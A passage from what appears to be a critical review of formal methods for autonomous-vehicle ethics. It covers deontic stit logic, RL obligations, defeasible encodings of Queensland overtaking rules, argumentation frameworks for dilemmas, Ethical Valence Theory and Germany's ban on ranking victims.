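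Right of way proved harder to formalise. A first attempt required each car either not to proceed or to have everyone else's consent. Under this rule, a car that is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding must make everyone else give way, which is unreasonable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace the rule with "if the car does not have right of way, it does not proceed". This is logically the same as "either it has right of way or it does not proceed", so the sliding car still has the same unreasonable obligation.

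Their main criticism of RSS concerns accidents between other cars. A driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind to do the same, until a third car runs into it. RSS works out a car's proper response to each other vehicle separately, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take this to mean that the car need not refrain from facilitating such an accident. In the logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing:

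[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]] ≡ [α dstit: φ],

where "dstit" means "deliberately sees to it that" and φ is the accident. On this reading, RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident.

The equivalence is sound, but the premise is debatable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced the pairwise calculation to keep computation manageable and to avoid contradictory demands, such as speeding up for the car behind while braking for the car ahead. Treating it as permission to endanger others requires a further inference. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also leave out rules 4 and 5 as too vague to formalise, and rule 5 is the one most likely to forbid facilitating an accident. None of the rules they did formalise forbids it, so the analysis does identify a real gap.

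### Checking a highway controller

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) was a preliminary version of the 2021 paper, which adds the account of assertive driving and a working model checker that determines which obligations a controller has.

The checker represents the controller as an automaton, with states, actions and a numerical weight on each transition. A history's value comes from its weights, for example as a discounted sum or as the shortest time to collision at any point. For each action, the checker finds the highest and lowest values that could follow. It discards any action whose highest value is below another action's lowest, then tests whether all the remaining actions guarantee A.

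An automaton of a single car represents other drivers' choices as chance, so the program compares each action's whole range of values instead of comparing the actions separately for each choice the other drivers might make. In the earlier example, braking was worth 6 or 2 and holding speed 5 or 1. Because these ranges overlap, the program would count both actions as optimal and miss the obligation to brake.

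Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. Their automaton is small enough to fit in one diagram, with states for passing the entry, driving on the highway, reaching the exit, abandoning the entry and colliding. They then modified it by adding a second car and a choice between yielding and not yielding, and tried two sets of weights. These are the results at the entry:

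| Property | Original | Modified, only yielding optimal | Modified, not yielding also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought to avoid a collision at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| May refrain from waiting for right of way (assertive) | Yes, trivially | No | Yes |
| May deliberately ensure that it does not wait (aggressive) | No | No | Yes |

In the original automaton, another car can always drive into this one, so no action guarantees safety. The car therefore has no obligation to avoid a collision unless it has abandoned the entry. It even has formal permission to collide at the next step, an absurd result for a safety check. The weaker obligation not to deliberately ensure a collision suits this situation better, since avoiding collisions altogether is a task for all the drivers together.

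The assertive permission holds trivially in the original automaton because the car can only wait, so its waiting never counts as deliberate. In the modified automaton, the car has either both the assertive and aggressive permissions or neither, and it gains them only if it loses its obligation to avoid a collision. The model allows only two actions at the entry, so it cannot represent a middle course such as edging forward. A finer model might allow one permission to hold without the other.

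Suppose the car is an ambulance that may need to leave the highway early. The original controller permits it to reach the exit within four steps. Under the modified controller, an ambulance that has merged politely loses this permission when the weights make continuing to cruise politely the only optimal action. The designer would probably not notice this from the weights alone.

The checker establishes that a controller has an obligation, not that it meets one. The aircraft agent's proofs tested whether a program followed its ranking, whereas these checks show which obligations follow from a ranking. In this logic, an agent that always acts optimally always meets its obligations, so a car that acts optimally under badly chosen weights would still meet every obligation those weights produce. Someone therefore has to compare those obligations with the ones people would accept.

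A broken obligation does not automatically carry over. If a car ought to ensure that it is back in its lane at the next moment but violates this obligation, it may have no such obligation when that moment comes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the obligation persists if the car acts optimally, but then its return to the lane is already certain.

### Obligations from expected value

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) replaces dominance with expected value. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward, and the agent's policy specifies which action to take in each state. Expected Act Utilitarian logic calculates an action's quality by taking the best action available at each moment that might follow and averaging the qualities of these best actions, weighted by probability. The optimal actions have the highest quality,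 and the agent still ought to ensure whatever they all guarantee. Obligations can now include probabilities, such as avoiding a place with at least 75% probability.

A well-known puzzle shows how expected value differs from dominance. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and a flood is coming. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. No option dominates another, so dominance permits all three. If the shafts are equally likely, expected value requires blocking neither, which saves nine miners rather than an average of five. Cignarale's *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) applies a related logic to this puzzle and to situations with several agents and incomplete information. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) bases obligations on an agent's beliefs,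 which would suit a car that must rely on imperfect sensors.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also add strategic obligations, which cover everything that follows if the agent keeps to its optimal policy. A car that ought to move out to pass an obstacle presumably ought to move back afterwards. An obligation based only on the present action cannot require the car to move back, because it has to hold whatever the car does later.

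None of the 2024 tests involves driving. The main one uses a small grid on which a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high winds. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and the shortest route passes a playground. The policy with the highest reward scored 142 but almost never avoided the playground. The researchers required at least a 75% probability of avoiding it, then adjusted the policy in small steps, improving compliance when it was below that level and reward otherwise. The adjusted policy scored almost 120 with compliance close to 75%.

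They also tried 24 random grids, on which the agent had to learn the rewards while mostly avoiding squares with coins. Average compliance levelled off below the required probability, which is 75% in the text but 70% in a figure caption. That is a poor result for obligations that the paper calls non-negotiable. The model checker scaled well. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, it checked each obligation in about 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor.

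In the drone example, obligation also has a different meaning. In the logic, obligations are whatever the optimal policy guarantees, but the drone's optimal policy does not avoid the playground. The designers impose the requirement to avoid it on the reward.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) separates an explicit reward for the mission from an implicit one that would make the norm optimal. The agent would then maximise the mission reward among the policies that are best by the implicit reward. Nobody has to write down the implicit reward, because the algorithm works with the formula for the norm. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this reasoning can be circular. If no ordinary reward can express a norm, the designer needs a logical formula to decide which histories have high value, although the logic was supposed to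 derive the norm from those values.

Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm. At each state, it keeps the actions whose chance of compliance from that state meets the threshold, then switches to the one with the best mission reward if this is an improvement. They state a theorem that the algorithm ends with a compliant policy that no single permitted change can improve.

The filter as printed does not guarantee this. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and a car has a 90% chance of completing the first part of its route without a violation and is certain to comply in the second. A more rewarding action in the second part has an 85% chance of compliance, so it passes the filter. But taking it lowers the chance of compliance over the whole route to 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%. The algorithm would need to recheck compliance from the start of the route after every change.

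The tests used one abstract problem with four states and one robot grid with six states. On the grid, the basic version found a policy that met the norm but did not have the highest possible reward. With random exploration and a norm about avoiding a hazard on the way to a goal, the best setting found the top policy in 42 of 100 runs.

### Proving what follows from a set of duties

Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give an algorithm for Horty's dominance logic that starts from a formula, whereas a model checker needs a complete model of one controller. The algorithm searches for a proof of the formula and, if the search fails, constructs a counter-model, which is a possible situation in which the formula is false. A person can then inspect the proof or the counter-model.

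They describe three uses. Duty checking tests whether an agent has an obligation, given a list of norms and facts. Compliance checking tests whether a proposed choice is consistent with that list. Joint fulfilment checking tests whether the agent can still meet all its obligations together.

Their road example has two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other in Britain. Each can keep left or right, and they collide if one keeps left and the other right. The law obliges both to keep left, and if both obey they pass safely. But Jade has no obligation to see to it that they do not collide, because Kai might keep right. The highway controller lacked the same obligation for the same reason.

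Lyon and van Berkel replace numerical values with a mark on the optimal choices, which an earlier proof showed to be equivalent. Their logic covers a single moment, so it cannot describe a trajectory. They acknowledge that such methods may be too slow for real-time decisions. The methods are better suited to examining a set of norms before a car uses it. The logic also assumes that each agent's obligations are consistent, so conflicts between explicit norms need other methods.

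### Learning permitted moves from compliant drivers

Values are hard to set, but careful drivers show which moves are acceptable. Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, learns permissions from these drivers and uses those permissions to derive obligations. Something is obligatory if it is true after every permitted move, and permitted if it is true after at least one.

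Each possible move has a degree of permission between 0 and 1. Suppose a car is at a red light and the model assigns driving through a permission of 0.6. The rule "do not move on red" then holds only to degree 0.4. The shortfall of 0.6 counts as an error, and training lowers the permission to drive through until the rule holds.

Sulc tested this on simulated drivers at a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. The drivers entered the crossing only when the light was green, no pedestrian was closer than 3 metres and there was no emergency vehicle, and they never stopped on it. Sulc did not give the model these rules. Its data consisted of about 1,570 steps by 300 drivers, which left out about 81 of 216 situations, including every case of a pedestrian close by on green. Sulc added one written rule, that a driver must never be on the crossing while a pedestrian is on it, and required every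 situation to have at least one permitted move.

The test used 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the hidden rules. In this table, a model flags any move whose degree of permission is below 0.5.

| Model | Violations flagged, pedestrian on crossing | Violations flagged, pedestrian 1–2 m away | Correct waits flagged | Situations with no permitted move | Compliant drivers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
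| Permit only observed moves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81 | 79% |
| Learn from drivers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 38% |
| Learn from drivers, then filter by the rule | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3 | 38% |
| Learn from drivers, the rule and the requirement | 100% | 29% | 24% | 0 | 20% |

The model that learned only from drivers permitted the car to enter on a green light even with a pedestrian in front of it. Applying the written rule as a filter prevented this but left some situations with no permitted move, the same problem that affects planners that reject every plan. The full model therefore also required at least one permitted move in every situation. Where the rule forbade entering, waiting was the only option left, so the model learned to permit waiting although no driver had demonstrated it.

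The full model is still far from safe. It missed 71% of the violations with a pedestrian 1 or 2 metres away, and it flagged a fifth of the compliant drivers. Sulc presents the experiment as an illustration and notes that a simple record of observed moves does as well as the model in familiar situations.

Learning from behaviour also mistakes actions people never take for forbidden ones. The simulated drivers never hesitated on green, and the training treated any move they avoided in a familiar situation as forbidden. No model learned that a car may wait on green when a pedestrian is some distance away, although the hidden rules allow it. A car trained this way could treat unusual caution as a violation.

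## Settling conflicts between norms by argument and priority

Lyon and van Berkel's logic assumes that each agent's obligations are consistent, but the norms of the road often conflict. A law may forbid overtaking and then allow it when the view is clear. A duty to protect a passenger may rule out the hard braking that would save a dog. Some researchers therefore rank the norms, work out which ones defeat which, and derive the car's manoeuvre from those left undefeated. Unlike the rules in a rulebook, these norms have no violation scores, so each either applies or doesn't.

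### Permissions that override prohibitions

Most traffic rules are defeasible, meaning they support a conclusion unless something stronger supports the opposite. In defeasible deontic logic, the arrow ⇒ denotes such a rule, and [O], [F] or [P] marks its conclusion as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. A strict rule, such as "a motorbike is a vehicle", has no exceptions. When two defeasible rules conflict, a superiority relation, written ≫, determines which one takes priority.

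Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, encoded seven of the Australian state's overtaking rules in this logic. Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. It becomes:

- r140: ⇒ [F] overtake
- r140exc: clear view, can safely overtake ⇒ [P] overtake
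- r140exc ≫ r140

The prohibition has no conditions, so it always applies. When the view is clear and overtaking is safe, the permission overrides it. The logic is sceptical, which means that if two rules support opposite conclusions and neither rule is superior, neither conclusion follows. Without the third line, the logic would not determine whether the car may overtake when overtaking is lawful.

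In a chapter of *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023), the group encodes Rule 141, which forbids overtaking to the left of a vehicle. Seven permissions serve as exceptions, including one for when the vehicle ahead is signalling and turning right. The law lets a driver pass to the left of a stationary vehicle if it is safe, but the corresponding permission also requires a marked lane. A car that followed the encoding might wait behind a stopped vehicle that a human driver could lawfully pass.

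The default conclusion matters when the car lacks information. *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules* (Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a simulated car may pass a long vehicle that is turning right. When the software has no evidence of a clear view, overtaking remains prohibited. If the fact that the view is clear is added, overtaking becomes permitted. The encoding of Rule 142 instead permits overtaking on the right by default and lists circumstances that forbid it. If the sensors miss one of those circumstances, the permission stays in force.

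### How far drivers agreed with the encoding

The group defined "clear view" and "safely" outside the logic, using 694 handwritten database queries that check speeds, positions and lanes, partly against thresholds from traffic research. If the queries set the safe distance at 10 metres, 9 metres is too close and 11 is acceptable. Much of the legal judgement is therefore in the queries rather than in the priorities between rules.

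To test the system, the group created eight overtaking scenarios in a driving simulator, with five manoeuvres in each. Two of the five were clearly legal or illegal, and three were close to a threshold. The software checked each manoeuvre every twentieth of a second and classified it as illegal if it found a violation at any moment. In one 11.1-second overtake, it found a violation at only one of the 222 moments checked, when the car failed to take account of an approaching vehicle.

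Thirty-two licensed drivers, eight of them driving instructors, watched videos of the manoeuvres and made 400 judgements. They agreed with the software about 84% of the time in clear cases and 59% in borderline ones, although the published counts of disagreements give 83% and 60%. The instructors were included as experts, but the paper does not report their rate of agreement separately.

A random guess would be right half the time, so 59% is weak support. Bhuiyan and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that the borderline cases really were borderline, but on that reasoning hardly any result could have counted against the encoding. The clear cases are better evidence that the software gets easy questions right, but they used distances such as 1 or 20 metres, so they provide little evidence about whether 10 metres is the right threshold. Disagreement between participants and the software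 does not prove the software wrong. Some participants, including instructors, called one manoeuvre illegal because it involved overtaking on the left, which Queensland allows in some circumstances.

The system also does not rank the manoeuvres it permits, so if following and overtaking are both lawful, a planner needs another ordering to choose between them. The 2023 paper presents the method as a way to make driving decisions, but the group had run it only in simulation and not in real time.

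In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke model exceptions to traffic rules because a vehicle sometimes has to break a rule to drive safely. In *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, Chan, Li and colleagues represent time and allow the person responsible for an obligation to differ from whoever carries out the act.

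### Arguments, attacks and accepted sets

Queensland's rules use the word "unless" to mark which norm has priority. When norms come from different laws and ethical principles, there may be no such wording to settle conflicts between them. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes LeSAC, a system that helps car designers resolve these conflicts and justify the result.

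In LeSAC, an argument is a chain of rules that leads from accepted facts to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if their conclusions contradict each other or impose obligations that the car cannot fulfil together. An argument can also attack an intermediate step in another argument, provided the step comes from a defeasible norm.

An attack succeeds, and is then called a defeat, unless the attacking argument is weaker. To compare two arguments, Yu and Lu look at the principle behind the last norm in each. (Their formula for this comparison is printed back to front, but their examples let the higher principle win.) A set of arguments is acceptable if:

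1. no argument in the set defeats another
2. the set defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members
3. the set contains every argument that it defends in this way.

More than one set can meet these conditions.

### A dog, a tree and a street lamp

In Yu and Lu's main driving example, an autonomous car with a passenger meets a dog in the road. Braking suddenly may endanger the passenger. Swerving into a street lamp will damage the lamp, and swerving into a tree will damage the car but leave the passenger safe. The norms rest on four principles:

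- **p₁:** the safety of citizens' lives has the highest priority.
- **p₂:** when it is safe, an animal's life is worth more than property.
- **p₃:** nobody may deliberately harm living animals.
- **p₄:** passengers have the same protection as other citizens.

The first principle ranks highest, p₃ and p₄ are equal, and p₂ ranks lowest.

| Norm | Content | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | If someone is a living citizen, keep them safe | p₁ |
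| n₂ | If the car ought to keep the passenger safe, it ought not to brake hard | p₁ |
| n₃ | If the dog is a living thing, do not hurt it | p₂ |
| n₄ | If the car ought not to hurt the dog, it ought to brake hard | p₂ |
| n₅ | If the car ought not to hurt the dog and may refrain from braking hard, it ought to swerve | p₂ |
| n₆ | If the car ought to swerve, it ought to hit the tree and spare the lamp | p₂ |
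| n₇ | If the car ought to swerve, it ought to hit the lamp and spare itself | p₂ |
| n₈ | A dog is a living thing | p₃ |
| n₉ | A passenger is a living citizen | p₄ |

These norms produce four arguments about what the car should do:

- **Do not brake hard.** The passenger is a living citizen (n₉), so the car ought to keep the passenger safe (n₁) and not brake hard (n₂).
- **Brake hard.** The dog is a living thing (n₈), so the car ought not to hurt it (n₃) and ought to brake hard (n₄).
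- **Hit the tree.** Since the car ought not to brake hard, it may refrain from doing so. It also ought not to hurt the dog, so it ought to swerve (n₅) and hit the tree (n₆).
- **Hit the lamp.** The reasoning is the same, but the last step uses n₇.

The arguments for and against hard braking attack each other. The argument against it ends with a norm based on p₁, and the argument for it ends with a norm based on p₂, so the passenger's safety takes priority and the car does not brake hard.

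The arguments for the tree and the lamp also attack each other, because the car cannot hit both. Each ends with a norm based on p₂, so the principles do not rank one above the other. One acceptable set has the car hit the tree and another has it hit the lamp.

Yu and Lu let the manufacturer's preference decide. They suppose that it prefers to spare the lamp, which is public property, since a warranty or insurance can cover the car. Under their rules for preferences, if the car had an obligation to hit the lamp, it would also have one to hit the tree. It cannot have both, so it has no obligation to hit the lamp. This reasoning uses only strict rules and accepted facts, so no other argument can attack it. The argument for the lamp fails, and the car hits the tree. (The general axiom is printed with this implication reversed, but Yu and Lu's other example has it the right way round.)

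The manufacturer's preferences cannot override the higher principles. LeSAC accepts a preference for an option only if the principles do not already rank the argument for that option below the competing one. For example, a manufacturer that wanted the car to brake hard to save the lamp and avoid repairs could not add that preference, because p₁ has already defeated the argument for braking.

### The explanation and what it omits

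LeSAC builds its explanation from the norms and principles behind the winning argument and its defence. In outline, the explanation for hitting the tree is:

1. The passenger is a citizen whose life the car must protect, so it must not brake hard (n₉, n₁, n₂, p₁).
2. The dog is a living animal, so the car ought not to hurt it (n₈, n₃).
3. Since the car may refrain from braking hard, it ought to swerve, and therefore to hit the tree (n₅, n₆, p₂).
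4. Protecting citizens ranks above protecting animals (p₂ < p₁).

The formal explanation leaves out the manufacturer's preference, which decided between the tree and the lamp. If the manufacturer had preferred to hit the lamp, the explanation would have differed only in having n₇ in place of n₆. Yu and Lu mention the preference when they restate the explanation in prose, and argue that the designer need not justify it further because the law leaves the manufacturer some discretion. But their own criteria for a good explanation include the reasons for rejecting alternatives. An investigator who asked why the car hit a tree would need those reasons, though the lamp's owner might not.

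The outcome also depends on Yu and Lu's debatable assumption that sudden braking may endanger the passenger but hitting a tree will not, a combination that would be unusual on a real road. Like the aircraft agent's concerns, the norms have no degrees, so even a small chance of bruising the passenger rules out hard braking, and gentle braking isn't an option.

Yu and Lu prove that the accepted conclusions of a well-defined system are always consistent, but the car may still be unable to act on them. Suppose that hitting either the tree or the lamp would injure the passenger, and the designer adds norms based on p₁ that forbid hitting either one. These norms would defeat the arguments for hitting either object but not the argument for swerving, because no rule in the example states that swerving means hitting one of them. The car would then be obliged to swerve but have no acceptable direction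 in which to do so.

Priorities may also differ between countries. In *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a conclusion can have a list of numbers, each giving its strength under a different ordering. A designer could assign each country a position in the list and see which arguments survive there. The researchers also replace first-order logic, in which no program can settle every question about what follows from what, with a simpler logic. They report that, for the kinds of formulas practical applications need, a well-known parsing algorithm can do the reasoning in polynomial time, so the computation grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger.

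### One crash and two rankings of values

An argument's strength can also depend on the value it promotes. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon proposed a framework in which one argument's attack on another fails if the attacked argument promotes a higher-ranked value. Jeromela's bachelor's thesis, *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2019), applies this framework to a crash in a tunnel.

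An autonomous car is driving through a tunnel with one lane in each direction. A drunk driver coming the other way, behind a motorcycle, suddenly moves into the car's lane. If the car stays in its lane, its passenger and the drunk driver will die. If it moves into the other lane, it will save them both but kill the motorcyclist. Jeromela sets out seven arguments, each based on a simplified version of deontology, which judges actions in themselves, or consequentialism, which judges them by their results.

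| Argument | Value | Claim | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Deontology | The car should never take an action that kills someone | b |
| b | Consequentialism | The car should change lane if fewer people will die | a, e |
| c | Deontology | Staying in lane also causes a death, since the passenger will die | a |
| d | Deontology | Letting the passenger die is less bad than directly killing someone | c |
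| e | Consequentialism | The car should put its passenger first, or people will avoid autonomous cars and traffic will be more dangerous | d |
| f | Consequentialism | Saving the drunk driver may lead to another crash | b |
| g | Consequentialism | Another crash is uncertain, but the extra death is certain | f |

If deontology ranks higher, *e* cannot defeat *d* and *b* cannot defeat *a*. Argument *d* defeats *c*, so *a* stands and defeats *b*. The accepted arguments are *a*, *d*, *e* and *g*, so the car continues and two people die. If consequentialism ranks higher, *a* cannot defeat *b*. Argument *g* defeats *f*, the only other threat to *b*, so *b* stands and defeats *a* and *e*. The accepted arguments are *b*, *d* and *g*, so the car changes lane and kills the motorcyclist.

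Arguments d and g survive under both rankings. A consequentialist can therefore accept that letting someone die differs from killing them and still want the car to change lane. The method usefully separates the disagreement about values from claims that both sides have reason to accept.

However, the accepted set under deontology oddly includes both a, which leads to the passenger's death, and e, which requires the car to put the passenger first. Jeromela acknowledges that deontological arguments could reasonably attack e, but omits those attacks to keep the example manageable. If a attacked e, the accepted set would be a, d and g. A missing attack can therefore make incompatible claims look compatible, and the software cannot detect this.

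In a longer version, Jeromela adds factual arguments, which outrank every value. One is that the car could hit the tunnel wall instead. A counterargument is that choosing the wall is no different from choosing a lane, because the consequences and moral implications would be the same. This counterargument combines a prediction with a moral judgement, and the prediction could be wrong. Hitting the wall might spare the motorcyclist, for example. Classing the counterargument as a fact rules out a third manoeuvre before anyone's values can count in its favour.

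### Who sets the priorities

In the Queensland encoding, legislators set most of the priorities through the wording of the exceptions, but the programmers still have to interpret that wording. Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, point out that encoding a law is a form of legal interpretation and that it is hard to get different coders to interpret a law the same way. Their trial of a shared method on Australian copyright law suggested a significant improvement over an earlier experiment. But coders who agree can still be wrong about the law, and the group notes in its chapter on rule 141 that only Australia's courts can interpret legislation authoritatively.

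Courts usually rule after a crash, but a manufacturer needs an answer beforehand. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) observes that an autonomous vehicle's general rules have to be fixed when it is built, because no human makes decisions during the drive. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) suggests treating the court as the audience whose values determine which arguments succeed. For a car, the manufacturer would have to predict how a future court would rank those values and build that prediction into the software.

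Yu and Lu base their ranking on "legal and ethical intuition". Few people would object to placing a passenger's life above a dog's, and the experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* also put safety first, usually treating efficiency, comfort and public acceptance as secondary. But putting safety first does not settle the tunnel case, because the safety of different people conflicts there.

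Another approach lets interested parties argue over whether a norm applies. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), software models of stakeholders, called avatars, debate a norm that forbids stopping on the road. The example has one avatar for a taxi company and one for law enforcement, and others could represent customers or the local administration. Breaking a norm counts as a violation only if the norm survives the debate. This records the conflicting interests, but whoever chooses the avatars and writes their arguments has great influence over the result, and people without an avatar, such as pedestrians in this example, have no say in it.

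### When the priorities run out

Systems differ in how they handle a conflict between norms that nobody has ranked. Suppose one rule obliges a car to go round an obstacle when it cannot stop in time, another forbids it to cross a double line, and neither rule is superior. Defeasible deontic logic then yields neither an obligation to cross nor a prohibition on crossing. A planner that treats the absence of a prohibition as permission may swerve towards an oncoming driver, while one that crosses only with explicit permission will stay in lane and hit the obstacle.

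LeSAC instead produces several acceptable sets. Without the manufacturer's preference, one contains hitting the tree, another contains hitting the lamp, and a third contains the obligation to swerve but neither target. A cautious designer might have the car act only on conclusions that appear in every set, but those conclusions would require it to swerve without specifying where. Picking one of the larger sets at random would give it a complete manoeuvre, but as with GenEth's ties, a random choice is harder to defend when people's lives depend on it.

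Leaving values unranked can also favour one of them. If neither value in the tunnel case outranks the other, every attack succeeds, and the largest acceptable set is b, d and g, the same as when consequentialism is ranked first. Argument a is excluded because it needs d to defend it against c, and d needs b to defend it against e, but a and b attack each other. The cautious approach would keep only g, which does not select a manoeuvre.

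*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes modifying some conflicting norms instead of only keeping or dropping them. For instance, the ban on crossing the double line could become a ban on crossing it when another vehicle is approaching. The car could then pass the obstacle on an empty road, but with a car approaching it would still have to choose between the obstacle and the other driver.

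## Ordering the claims of different road users

A designer can rank the duty to avoid a crash above a ban on crossing a line without ranking any people. Avoiding a ranking of people is harder when every manoeuvre will hurt someone and the choice of manoeuvre determines who is hurt. Ethical Valence Theory ranks the people and uses that ranking to choose the manoeuvre. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) presents the theory as a "what if" study of how cars would behave under different moral positions, and does not claim that any of them is correct.

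### Claims, valences and profiles

In this theory, the vehicle's passengers and everyone around it have a moral claim on its behaviour. A person's claim is stronger the more badly a collision would hurt them. A valence is an extra weight on the claim, representing how socially acceptable it is to give that kind of person priority.

Evans and colleagues illustrate valences with a ranking by age and type of road user, from highest to lowest:

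1. Pedestrians aged 18 or under
2. Pedestrians aged 65 or over
3. Vehicle passengers aged 18 or under
4. Vehicle passengers aged 65 or over
5. Other adult pedestrians
6. Other adult vehicle passengers

This order is based on surveys suggesting that people in Western countries prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. Between two groups, the one with more people in the higher categories has the higher valence. A car carrying a child and a pensioner therefore has a higher valence than one carrying a child and a younger adult.

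A moral profile determines how the passengers' claims weigh against everyone else's. Designers choose it in advance, much as users of Millan Blanquel's system choose an ethical theory. The paper gives two examples:

- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as this does not put the vehicle's own passengers at severe risk.
- **Threshold egoism** protects the passengers, as long as this does not put anyone with a higher valence at severe risk.

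Both leave room for some partiality towards passengers, who may see the car as acting on their behalf.

### From valences to a manoeuvre

The theory applies only in dilemmas, where no available action meets all three of the car's duties: not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger other road users, and to obey traffic rules. The car first checks each action against these duties. If any action meets all three, an ordinary planner makes the choice.

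1. It predicts the collision that each action would cause and calculates the harm to each road user as *c* × |*v*₂ − *v*₁|, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are that road user's velocities before and after impact. The constant *c* is larger for road users who are more likely to suffer serious injury. The model assumes that hitting a pedestrian does not slow the car at all, so this does its passengers no harm.
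2. It averages the harm over what might happen. An action has an 80% chance of working as planned and a 10% chance of putting the car on each neighbouring path. At the edge of the range, where there is only one neighbour, the chances are 90% and 10%.
3. It ranks the road users by valence.
4. It applies the profile. Under risk-averse altruism, it discards actions that are severe for its passengers, then minimises the expected harm to the road user with the highest valence. If actions tie, it picks the one that is best for the passengers. If it has discarded every action, it simply minimises the passengers' expected harm.

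"Severe" usually means at least a 10% chance of serious injury. The limits are speed differences, such as 6.94 m/s (25 km/h) for hitting a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s (28 km/h) for a frontal collision.

### A child, a wall and an oncoming car

Evans and colleagues simulated a BMW X5 carrying a child and two adults. The BMW can go straight and hit a child crossing the road, swerve left into an oncoming Citroën carrying a child and an old person, or swerve right into a wall. The child on foot has the highest valence, followed by the people in the Citroën and then those in the BMW.

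| Initial speed of each car | Collision | Closing speed (m/s) | Expected harm, BMW | Expected harm, Citroën | Expected harm, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Citroën | 23.1 | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | 14.1 | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 14.2 | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s | Citroën | 14.87 | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian | 5.63 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
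| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 6.07 | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

(For the collision with the Citroën, the published figures use a probability of 0.8 for harm to the BMW and 0.9 for harm to the Citroën. Using 0.9 for the BMW's harm in both swerves would not change any choice described here.)

At 15 m/s, the altruistic car hits the child and the egoistic car hits the wall. At 7.5 m/s, they swap.

This counterintuitive result follows from the conditions in the profiles. At the higher speed, hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic profile does not require it. Hitting the child would also be severe, so the egoistic profile does not allow it. At the lower speed, neither impact is severe, so the altruistic car can hit the wall to spare the child, and the egoistic car can hit the child to spare its passengers. Because impacts count as severe at a lower speed for pedestrians than for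 frontal collisions, both cars would hit the wall at impact speeds between about 25 and 28 km/h.

The published algorithm does not quite match these results. Severity depends on the closing speed in the results, but on the change in the BMW's own speed in the algorithm. Hitting the Citroën at the lower speed would change the BMW's speed by only about 5 m/s, because the BMW is twice as heavy, so the algorithm would allow it. The child on foot is equally safe whether the BMW hits the Citroën or the wall, so the tie-break favours the BMW's passengers, who would suffer less from hitting the Citroën. The altruistic car would therefore hit the Citroën, with two people inside, instead of the wall. This can happen because the procedure protects the road user with the highest valence and ignores everyone ranked between that person and the passengers.

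The test covered one scene at two speeds and assumed perfect knowledge of everyone's position. It showed that the profiles can produce different choices, but did not check whether the harm scores predict real injuries or whether the public would accept the results.

### The ranking of lives

If the pedestrian is 40 years old and everything else stays the same, the egoistic profile no longer requires the car to spare the pedestrian from severe harm, because an adult pedestrian ranks below a car with a child in it. At 15 m/s, the car would have hit the wall to avoid a child, but it hits the adult at about 50 km/h.

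The main objection to ranking categories of road users is that it becomes a ranking of lives. Germany's federal transport minister appointed an ethics commission in 2016, whose fourteen members, according to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, included philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates. Rule 9 of the commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

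The commission's rules were guidance, but Germany wrote a similar ban into law in 2021. The provision is section 1e(2), number 2, in Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the official online edition of the Road Traffic Act. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that:

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm
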